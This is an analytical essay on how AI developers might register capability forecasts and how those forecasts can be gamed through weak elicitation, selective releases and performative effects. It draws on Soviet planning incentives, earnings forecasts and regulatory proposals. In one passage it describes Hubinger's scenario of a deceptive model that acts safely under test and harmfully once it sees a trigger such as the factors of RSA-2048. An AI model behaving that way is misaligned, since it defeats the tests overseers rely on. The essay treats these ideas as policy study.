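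Waiting makes prediction easier. During a long training run, engineers can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. A developer that registers 61 to 67% after seeing a checkpoint score 63% may well be right, but only because there was little left to predict. Chan proposes that developers make their predictions in a monitored setting where they can't run the tests. Someone then has to supervise the forecasters, and Chan warns against restrictions so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. A simpler check would let the developer register late but require it to declare every result it has seen. The grader could then compare the developer's error with the error from simply repeating the latest checkpoint's score. An auditor would still have to read the company's test logs to confirm that the declaration was complete.

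Weak elicitation is harder to catch because nobody has to lie. Testers often try several prompts and harnesses before settling on a score. If their first attempt gives 64%, inside the interval, they can stop there, even if another week's work would have given 72%. If it gives 50%, they can keep working until the score reaches 55%. They can also get a score inside the interval by luck. If each set-up independently has a 30% chance of producing one, a developer that tries five has an 83% chance of getting at least one.

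Fixing the set-up in advance prevents this search, but the developer can still choose a weak set-up. Outside testers can detect that only by trying to beat the developer's score with their own methods. They need deep access to the model, perhaps including permission to fine-tune it, which increases the risk of leaks. They may also know less than the developer about how to make the model perform well, in which case their failure to beat the score proves little.

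Finally, the developer can choose what to release and when. If it has one version that scores 64% and another that scores 72%, it can release the weaker one, claim a correct prediction and keep the stronger one for its own staff. If its only version scores 50%, it can delay the release until further training brings the score up to 55%. Making the prediction about a particular training run and testing the strongest internal version on a fixed date would prevent both. In METR's review of Anthropic, the estimated speed-up was larger when unreleased models were included, which suggests that the choice of version can matter. But the company would have to show outsiders a product it hasn't announced and may never sell. The model may also be unfinished on the fixed date, which would make its score a poor guide to what customers will get.

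### How the Soviet Union paid for honest targets

Chan points out that underestimating a model's capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them, because it may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A regulator might therefore want to penalise underestimation more heavily. But if it penalises only underestimation, a forecast of 100% can never incur a penalty. Every developer would have reason to register 100%, and the regulator would learn nothing from the predictions.

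Even a small penalty for overestimation would change this, and economists can calculate by how much. Soviet planners faced the opposite problem. Factory managers earned a bonus for beating their targets and lost money for missing them, so they gained by convincing the planners that their factories could produce very little. The planners couldn't drop targets and just pay for output, because other factories needed to know roughly how much would arrive.

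A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and paid them more for choosing higher ones. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out in 1976 how managers should respond. If *ŷ* is the announced target and *y* is actual output, the bonus, apart from a fixed sum, is

*βŷ* + *α*(*y* − *ŷ*) if output reaches the target

*βŷ* − *γ*(*ŷ* − *y*) if it falls short

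The rate *α* has to be lower than *β*, and *β* lower than *γ*. A manager who knows exactly what the factory will produce then does best to announce that amount. Announcing one unit too few earns *α* on that unit instead of *β*, and announcing one unit too many earns *β* but costs *γ*.

A manager who is uncertain can consider raising the target by one unit. This always adds *β* to the bonus. If output exceeds the target, the manager loses *α*, for a net gain of *β* − *α*. If output falls short, the manager loses *γ*, for a net loss of *γ* − *β*. With *F* as the probability of falling short, the manager should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

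(1 − *F*)(*β* − *α*) = *F*(*γ* − *β*)

*F* = (*β* − *α*) / (*γ* − *α*)

The best target is therefore a quantile of the manager's forecast, the level that output has probability *F* of falling below.

If a factory is equally likely to produce any amount from 900 to 1,200 tonnes, and the rates are *α* = 7, *β* = 10 and *γ* = 16 roubles per tonne, then *F* is 3/9 and the best target is 1,000 tonnes, a third of the way up the range. On average, a manager who announces 900 tonnes instead gains 850 roubles from extra overfulfilment and smaller shortfalls but loses 1,000 roubles for announcing 100 tonnes less, and so ends up 150 roubles worse off.

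Soviet rules required *α* to be at least 30% below *β* and *γ* to be at least 30% above it. If both differences are exactly 30%, *F* is one half and the manager should announce the median, which is 1,050 tonnes for this factory.

### From factory targets to capability forecasts

The bonus can also be written as a payment for actual output minus a penalty for error:

*βy* − (*β* − *α*) × (output above target) − (*γ* − *β*) × (shortfall)

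A regulator could borrow the error penalty. If a developer is penalized *u* for each point by which the result exceeds its forecast and *o* for each point by which the result falls below it, its best forecast is the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile of the results it considers possible, weighted by their probability. When *o* is zero, this quantile is 1, so penalizing only underestimation leads developers to register the highest possible score.

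If *u* is nine times *o*, the best forecast is the 90th percentile. A developer with the bell-curve belief of 55 to 65% would register about 64%. This figure is useful as long as everyone reads it as a level that the score should exceed only one time in ten, but it misleads anyone who takes it as the developer's central estimate. The interval score applies the same principle, with a ratio of 19 to 1 at one end and 1 to 19 at the other.

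The rest of the Soviet scheme doesn't work well for AI regulation. Planners were happy to pay *β* for every tonne of steel because they wanted more of it, but a regulator doesn't want to pay for hacking ability. Without that payment, a developer loses nothing by holding a model's score down to match its forecast.

Weitzman also considered managers who could raise output with extra effort. A manager whose factory was about to miss its target would make the effort if it cost less than *γ* per unit. The planners would welcome this, because it made the announced target more reliable. In a capability test, effort that pulls the score towards the forecast is harmful, because the test is meant to measure what the model can do.

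A regulator also wouldn't know exactly which quantile the developer was reporting. Weitzman found that risk-averse managers choose more cautious targets than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on preferences the planners can't see. A developer that feared one very large penalty would similarly shift its forecast away from the outcome that would trigger it.

Managers also had to think about later years. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes how planners use today's performance to set tomorrow's targets, so a factory that does well now faces a harder target later. The 1971 reform was supposed to reduce this problem by fixing the rates for five years. Lecture slides by Grigoriadis state that self-chosen targets still failed in practice because of the ratchet, though slides are weak evidence about a whole economy. An AI developer would face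 a similar temptation to hold back if one high score led a regulator to demand stricter safeguards for every later model.

### Judging the reasoning and the record

Chan suggests two ways to discourage inflated forecasts without setting exact penalty rates. The first is for a regulator to judge the work behind a forecast as well as the number. Two developers might both register 60 to 70%, one with results from small models and a fitted curve, the other with a remark about allowing for unexpected progress. The regulator would give the first forecast more credit, which makes it harder to inflate a number without explanation. But the judges need expertise, they may be swayed by good writing, and the supporting work would reveal more to competitors than the range alone.

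Chan also suggests looking for developers that consistently overestimate and penalising them. One inflated forecast looks like an honest mistake, and the number needed to rule that out depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose a developer inflates its forecasts for 20 benchmarks by one standard error each. If the errors are independent, their average will typically be about 4.5 standard errors from zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and an honest forecaster would overestimate by at least that much about one time in 12.

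Four releases with the same bias would double the distance to 2.8 standard errors, assuming the releases are independent. So the penalty would come several models late. It might also fall on an honest developer whose method had a persistent flaw, though an honest developer should at least correct the flaw after the second or third model.

### Earnings that beat expectations

Publicly traded companies have faced a milder version of this temptation for decades. Analysts forecast each company's earnings per share, and managers can influence the forecasts through what they disclose and when. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, studied forecasts from 1984 to 2001. Analysts typically started the year with forecasts that were too high and lowered them as the annual earnings announcement approached. Until 1991, the median forecast was still slightly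 too high just before the announcement. From 1992 to 1994, it fell below actual earnings about two months before the announcement, and from 1995 about three months before.

After 1992, the median final gap was only one cent per share. But a cent can turn a miss into a beat, and research that Richardson and colleagues cite found that share prices fall more after a miss than they rise after a beat of the same size.

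If managers were steering the forecasts, they should have done it most when they were about to sell shares, and the study's results fit this. For a typical company whose insiders were net sellers after the announcement, the last forecasts were too low 66% of the time, compared with 54% when insiders were not net sellers. Forecasts switched from too high to too low in 27% of cases when insiders were net sellers and 21% when they were not.

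The researchers couldn't observe managers' private guidance, so their evidence is indirect. Insiders might have sold after good news that surprised everyone. That would less easily explain the change from optimism to pessimism before the announcement, but differences of 12 and six percentage points are small enough that they could have other causes.

Companies still beat forecasts far more often than they miss them. The data company FactSet (2026) reports that 87% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, beat the earnings forecasts for the second quarter of 2026. That quarter was unusually good, but FactSet's averages are still 78% over five years and 76% over ten (Butters, 2026). If the forecasts were honest medians, companies should beat them about half the time over a long period. These figures don't show why the forecasts are too low, and company guidance isn't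 always negative. For the third quarter, 70 companies had issued positive earnings guidance and 41 had issued negative guidance.

An AI developer could copy the pattern by revising its own forecasts. It might register 75% before training, while it is raising money, cut this to 60% just before the test, and then announce that a score of 66% had beaten expectations. A grader can prevent this by scoring every dated revision, including the original 75%. The developer can still update its forecast honestly, but it can't erase an earlier one.

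The parallel with earnings forecasts is imperfect. Analysts make those forecasts, so managers have to influence the analysts, while an AI developer writes its own prediction. Auditors check company accounts, but no comparable system exists for benchmark scores. Researchers could also detect the bias in earnings forecasts because hundreds of companies report every quarter, and a handful of AI developers with a few releases each will produce much less data.

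A developer may also have reason to predict too low on some tests and too high on others. Investors reward a company for beating a forecast, while a safety regulator might respond to an unexpectedly high hacking score with restrictions. A regulator could therefore compare a developer's errors on the tests it advertises with its errors on tests of dangerous abilities. If results are repeatedly above the forecasts for coding and below the forecasts for hacking, it's plausible that the developer skewed them on purpose, though honest forecasts can show the same pattern.

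### Forecasts that change their own results

Even a developer that isn't trying to cheat can affect a result by predicting it. If it predicts that a model has little chance of passing a hacking test, the testers may spend less time on elicitation, which makes failure more likely.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence the outcome. If a forecaster states a probability *p*, the event's actual probability becomes *f*(*p*). A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still accurate after everyone reacts to it.

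There can be several fixed points. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how the researchers assumed readers would respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate if the newspaper printed them. Someone who cared about the bank would much prefer 10%, but accuracy alone gives no reason to choose it.

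Worse, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. The expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and the forecaster normally can't change the second term. But if the true probability *q* depends on the forecast *p*, the forecaster can shrink that term by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more certain.

Suppose a model's chance of passing the hacking test is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the developer's forecast, because a higher forecast makes the testers try harder. The only accurate forecast is 60%, which has an expected penalty of 0.24. If the developer forecasts 100% instead, the real chance rises to 80%, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but the expected penalty falls to 0.20, the lowest possible.

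The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the chance of passing is 0.48 + 0.2*p*, the accurate forecast is still 60%, but a forecast of about 63% scores best, and the real chance is then about 61%. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the gap between the stated probability and the real chance can't exceed the strength of the influence (0.5 or 0.2 in these examples) times the stated probability's distance from 50%.

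Oesterheld and colleagues found that a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for yes-or-no questions. But such rules must penalize a mistake around one probability vastly more than the same mistake around another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error if the designer knows only a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the result. A benchmark score has many possible values, so most capability predictions fall into this harder category.

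The researchers also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, randomly generating each forecast's influence on those outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the stated and true probabilities averaged 0.10. Large errors can therefore occur without bad luck or ignorance, but the simulation can't be used to estimate their size in AI testing, because nobody has measured how strongly a registered forecast affects a model's score.

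A better approach is to weaken the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market with many small traders ends up close to a fixed point, because each trader has little effect on the outcome. A developer could similarly ask many outsiders for forecasts, or hide its own forecast from the people who train and test the model. But engineers couldn't use a hidden forecast to check that training was going to plan, which is partly why OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecasts.

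Even then, a developer has more control over the outcome than the forecasters in this theory, who influence it only through their predictions. A manager who has seen the sealed forecast could still order more training or less testing, so the people who know the forecast should not make those decisions.

### What disclosure costs

Publishing honest predictions can also help a developer's competitors. When OpenAI released the losses of its models, it acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. A registered prediction could reveal more than those figures, because it would describe a model that doesn't exist yet. A competitor might estimate from a predicted loss how much compute the company planned to use and how well its small experiments had gone.

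thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its losses as well, but thought that American securities law might make this difficult. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time and was in a quiet period, when a company restricts what it says to investors, until 14 December 2026. He also mentioned Section 11, which lets investors sue over false statements or important omissions in the document a company files before selling shares. If Anthropic already had the loss figures, investors could ask why that document didn't include them. They could also challenge every choice behind the numbers.

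thezvi didn't know how serious these risks were. They can't be a general obstacle for listed companies, since Microsoft published a loss for its own model. But legal risk still affects what companies choose to predict. A lawyer who worries that investors will sue over a missed forecast will advise a wide interval or no forecast at all, which is exactly what a registry should discourage.

He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who argued that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. This is a fair challenge to a company that refuses all disclosure, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI said releasing them had a downside, which may differ between companies. Calvin suspected that METR had already seen Anthropic's losses in the redacted part of its review, though he had no inside information.

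A developer can share its predictions confidentially with an evaluator or regulator, which can then respond before the model's release without competitors learning what was predicted. However, the public has to trust that body, and its staff may need rules against trading on what they learn. Alternatively, the developer can publish a hash of the prediction immediately and the full text when the model is released. Competitors can test the model themselves by then, so they learn much less from the prediction. But a sealed prediction gives outsiders no early warning, which is a serious drawback if the predicted ability is dangerous.

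For such abilities, it seems best to combine the two. The developer would give a regulator confidential access to the prediction from the start and publish it on a date fixed in advance, even if the model is cancelled. For ordinary benchmarks, a sealed prediction may be enough. A developer could also publish the width of each interval immediately but keep its position secret. Outsiders could then see whether the prediction was vague, while competitors would learn little about the expected score, except when a very narrow interval suggested that it was close to 0 or 100%.

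## What a missed prediction should lead to

When a model scores far above its registered interval, the obvious response is to treat it with more caution. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A developer that mispredicts its model's abilities understands the model poorly.
2. A developer that understands its model poorly makes less reliable claims about the model's safety.
3. Less reliable safety claims call for more caution.

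In one invented case, a model translates Welsh poetry far better than its developer predicted, which threatens nobody. In another, a developer registers a prediction that its model will score 90 to 100% on a test of writing software exploits, and it scores 98%. That model is dangerous even though the prediction was right.

### A Welsh poem and a working exploit

A single miss is some evidence of poor understanding, but limited evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a developer's 90% intervals contain 90% of results or only 70%. One miss should raise the outsider's probability for the lower figure from 50% to 75%, while one correct prediction should reduce it from 50% to 44%.

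The cause of the miss also matters. The Welsh score may have been high because the training data contained more Welsh verse than the developer realised, which would be a mistake about one small part of the data. If the cause was a new post-training method that also improved coding and reasoning, the developer misjudged the whole model. A regulator can start to distinguish these cases by checking whether other scores were also above their predicted intervals.

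A missed prediction also weakens some safety claims more than others. Suppose the developer claims that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. An unexpectedly high coding score is a reason to doubt that claim, because hacking draws on the same skills. An unexpectedly high score in Welsh poetry is a much weaker reason. If the developer instead claims that its filters stop users from getting help with an attack, the accuracy of its capability predictions is little evidence either way, and testers have to try to get past the filters.

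How much caution a doubtful claim calls for depends on how much harm would result if it were false. The Welsh translator needs little extra caution if tests of its dangerous abilities gave the expected results. The exploit-writing model needs strong safeguards even though its score was expected. A rule based only on missed predictions would therefore delay the translator's release while allowing the exploit-writing model to be released.

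The argument therefore supports further investigation after a missed prediction, especially of dangerous abilities that depend on the same skills as the surprising ability. Regulators would still need limits on the dangerous abilities themselves.

### Predicting a second round of tests

Chan describes a procedure called a prediction evaluation for judging developers by their predictions. The essay is undated, but it must be later than March 2023 because Chan credits a post from that month with an earlier version of the idea.

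In a prediction evaluation, the developer uses a finished model's results on earlier tests to predict how it will do on new ones. The aim is to find out whether the developer knows how test results carry over to new situations, which matters because users will put a model to far more uses than testers can try.

Chan's main example is an imaginary licensing system, in which developers of high-risk models need approval before release. It has six steps:

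1. The developer submits its model and initial tests, and the regulator writes new tests of the same general kind with more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored setting where it can't run the new tests.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands over its answers.
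6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model does.

The regulator can make the task harder by describing only some of the new tests, showing the developer fewer initial results, or limiting the developer's time and computing power. It can also make the new tests less like the old ones, for example by giving the model different tools or testing whether it helps with a different set of chemical weapons.

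If the developer gets only about half the answers right, Chan would treat this as evidence that the developer doesn't understand how the model's behaviour generalises. Depending on how much harm the model could do, the regulator could ask for more extensive tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block release or further training until the developer does well in a later prediction evaluation. Chan leaves open when each response would be appropriate.

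Getting half the predictions right is a fair baseline for guessing only if the model passes about half the tests. If it passes 90 out of 100, a developer that predicts a pass every time gets 90% right without knowing which tests the model will pass. The regulator could instead ask for probabilities and compare the developer's Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives every test the same probability.

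### Whether the exercise is worth running

Chan first objects that a developer unsure how its results generalise could run more tests. If those also suggested that the model was safe, the developer might be justified in releasing it, even if some results were surprising.

This objection is strong when tests are easy to run and resemble real use. But if a model behaves safely in all of 300 randomly chosen tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%, and that limit applies only to situations like those tested. A developer that can also predict results on deliberately unfamiliar tests has some reason to trust its judgement about untested situations. If testers are going to run the tests anyway, writing down predictions first takes little extra work. Chan suggests that evaluators start with low-stakes experiments of this kind inside their own organisations.

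Chan also objects that predictors may not differ enough to make comparison useful. If one developer gets 75% of its predictions right in the long run and another gets 70%, each would need to predict the results of about 640 independent tests before the expected gap reached two standard errors. Perhaps nobody can predict test results well. Chan thinks this would be useful to know, but there would be less point in testing each developer separately once it was established.

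### Prediction without understanding

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023), the earlier post that Chan credits, argued that regulators should test whether developers understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it. Developers would need to show greater understanding for more capable models. Hubinger was more sceptical of prediction, listing it as one possible test but considering it insufficient.

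One of his reasons is that a developer can predict well without understanding much, for example by training a similar model and seeing what it does. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts, extrapolated from smaller models, came close to this and gave little insight into why GPT-4 could solve a particular problem.

Hubinger also doubted that skill at predicting performance on ordinary tasks would carry over to the behaviour he worried about most, a model that acts safely during tests and harmfully later. Testers may be unable to create the conditions that trigger the harmful behaviour. He alluded to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. In principle, a model could behave well until it sees the factors, which no tester can show it.

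These objections are weaker for capabilities than for a model's intentions. Hubinger thought that a deceptive model could easily fake good intentions but would struggle to hide an ability when developers train it directly on the task. A regulator preparing for a model that can write exploits also benefits from an accurate forecast, even if the forecaster can't explain it.

In a comment under the post, Hubinger suggested that if AI progress is slow enough, requiring companies to explain failures after they happen might be enough. A regulator could also ask for an explanation after a missed prediction. Because people easily find explanations for results they already know, the developer should have to derive a new prediction from its explanation. For example, if the developer says that extra code in the training data caused a high score, it could register a prediction of how much the same data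 will raise a small model's score, then train one.

### Other uses for a forecast

Three other proposals give forecasts a role in regulation. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies disclose their expectations before training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would require developers to defend the assumptions behind their safety tests. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that forecasts of disaster trigger a pause.

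| Proposal | What someone has to predict | Who sees the prediction | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | Whether a finished model will pass each new test | The regulator | More tests, extra conditions or a block on release |
| Belfield | The capability level of a model before training | The public, or governments if the details are sensitive | Preparation, and questions if the forecast doesn't fit the training plan |
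| Barnett and Thiergart | What future models will be able to do | Outside experts, and the public where safe | A halt if the developer can't justify its assumptions |
| Abaluck | The probability of specific dangerous events | A regulator | A pause until the probability falls |

Of the four, only Chan's proposal makes inaccurate predictions the direct reason for a regulator to act.

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess risks before and during training and to be open about how they do it. Building on that promise, Belfield suggests that they share a model's expected capability level and its planned dates, training compute and data, and say whether it is likely to approach a risk threshold. Evaluators could then reserve time for testing, and governments could prepare cyber defences or retraining services. He argues that this would take companies little effort, because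 they should already have the information.

Outsiders could also check whether the expected capability level is plausible given the compute, data and length of training. But this check has become less reliable as post-training has grown more important. An honest forecast for GPT-5, for example, could have looked too high for its training compute. Belfield doesn't ask for a numerical interval, so a company could state an expected risk level that covers a wide range of scores.

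Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is much stricter. They list seven assumptions behind attempts to forecast dangerous models, including that the forecasts are accurate. They write that a good track record could give evaluators some confidence, but no such records existed in 2024. There may also be too few generations of models to build one before the models become dangerous. Registered predictions would begin to build a record, and each miss would make it harder for a developer to defend its forecasts.

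Barnett and Thiergart argue that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions behind the systems' safety evaluations very probably hold. They say developers can't currently justify several of these assumptions, so strict enforcement would probably stop work on the most advanced models immediately. People who think these models are too dangerous to build may welcome that. But as long as every developer fails the standard, the rule doesn't reward any of them for predicting better than the others.

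Abaluck would have a government agency or its contractor run several AI models as forecasters, with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters within one, three, six and 12 months if the company continued as planned. If the probability crossed a set limit, the company would have to pause development, and people could then audit it. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the limit open but says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

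He specifies these forecasts more exactly than most predictions of benchmark scores. One example assumes that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecasters would give the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

Forecasts of disaster risk are very hard to check. If a high forecast leads a regulator to block a release, nobody learns what the release would have caused. When releases go ahead, disasters should be rare even if the forecasts are much too low. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 independent releases a 1% risk of disaster and the true risk is 3%. The chance of no disaster is still 54%, compared with 82% if the forecasts are right.

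Abaluck would therefore test the AI forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and compare their accuracy with that of human forecasters. In his analysis of public forecasting data, the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. His forecasters would have inside information, which might improve their results. But forecasters that predict benchmark scores well may still predict disasters poorly, for much the same reason that Hubinger doubted prediction tests.

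### The dates that Europe asks for

At least one set of rules already calls for forecasts from developers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for the most capable models. A company that signs it commits to defining tiers for each main risk, based on measurable levels of capability. For each risk, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

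The Code allows companies to give time ranges or probability distributions but doesn't require either. A company has to justify its estimate and explain the uncertainties, but it could apparently satisfy the Code with a single date. Even if it gives a range, it doesn't have to state the probability that the range is correct.

The Code does better on record-keeping. A signatory must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The same applies to updates, each of which needs a date, a version number and an explanation of the changes. An outside body can therefore see what the company predicted and when. But the measure on estimated dates has no rule for deciding whether an estimate was right or what should happen if it was wrong.

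The commitment is also voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code isn't legally binding but is the default way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign the Code.

Forecasting when a company will reach a tier is different from predicting a model's score. Suppose a hacking tier starts at 80% on some test, the company's best model scores 50%, and scores have been rising by two points a month. At that rate, scores will reach 80% in 15 months. If score forecasts have a standard error of 10 points, the date has a standard error of about five months, and the 90% range is about seven to 23 months.

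Suppose the company's next model appears after 12 months and scores 95%. The date forecast was right, because the company reached the tier within the predicted range of dates. But the same trend predicted 74%, with a 90% interval of about 58 to 90%, so the score was an upward capability surprise. The company can also change the date by bringing out the model earlier or later. A record of accurate dates therefore doesn't show that a developer can predict what each model will do.

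The Code comes closer to addressing particular models in the report that companies send to the AI Office before a release. Companies need to give only a "high-level description" of how future versions and more advanced models may differ from current ones in capabilities and behaviour, whereas OpenAI planned in 2023 to register performance predictions before training.

Companies and officials are still working out how to make the estimates. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework with a section for estimated dates of reaching higher tiers. In March 2026, a taskforce of companies that had signed the Code discussed forecasting methods. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. A combined forecast may well be more accurate than a typical company's,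 but it can't show which company misjudged its own models, so the AI Office would need to keep the individual estimates as well.

### Forecasts in the companies' own rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives no estimated dates for reaching them. The document is only a public summary of the company's framework under the Code, so OpenAI may have given those dates to the AI Office.

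The summary's top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical level that OpenAI assigned to Astra in September 2026. If OpenAI had already filed an estimate for that tier, the AI Office could check whether Astra reached it earlier than expected, but outsiders can't.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model needs extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that it will reach the Critical level. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI applies the framework to a checkpoint from the training run.

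This framework also extends testing to minor updates, and to smaller models derived from larger ones, if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is close to a rule for acting on a missed prediction, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to record a numerical expectation first. OpenAI can therefore decide after seeing the result whether an increase was unexpected.

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart examined safety plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which were forward-looking. The usual approach was to look for early abilities that should appear before dangerous ones and, if they appeared, to stop until safeguards were ready. This doesn't require a predicted score, but it depends on the early ability appearing soon enough to give a warning. If a dangerous ability needs only twice the compute of its early sign, a company that tests after every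 fourfold increase in compute could miss the warning.

The numerical forecasts that Anthropic showed METR aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how the company would respond if one of them missed.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Another clause in the European Commission's Code could connect missed predictions with caution. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin for uncertainty, which might reflect, for example, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

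The Code gives no formula, but a company could calculate such a margin from its past forecasting errors. Suppose again that a hacking tier starts at 80%, and that the company wants no more than a 1% chance of crossing it before the safeguards are ready. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 3 points, it should prepare the safeguards once it forecasts a score of 73% or more. If the standard error is 10 points, it should prepare them once the forecast reaches 57%.

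A single miss would then have a moderate effect. If nine past forecasts were each off by 3 points and a tenth was off by 12, the typical error (root mean square) would rise from 3 to 4.7 points. The company would have to start preparing when a forecast reached 69% instead of 73%. Repeated large misses would lower the trigger much further.

This method gives sensible results in both invented cases. An error about Welsh poetry wouldn't change the margin for hacking unless its cause also affected hacking forecasts. The model that was correctly predicted to write exploits would need safeguards because its forecast was above the tier, even if the developer's past forecasts had been accurate.

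The word "similar" is the weak point, because a company could leave out an embarrassing coding forecast by arguing that coding and hacking are different skills. The company should therefore name the forecasts that count before it knows how they turned out. The margin would also be rough, because a company with only ten past forecasts can't estimate its typical error precisely. Until it has a longer record, it could use the typical error of the best methods in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, about 8 to 10 points. It would then have to prepare once its forecast reached about 57 to 61%.
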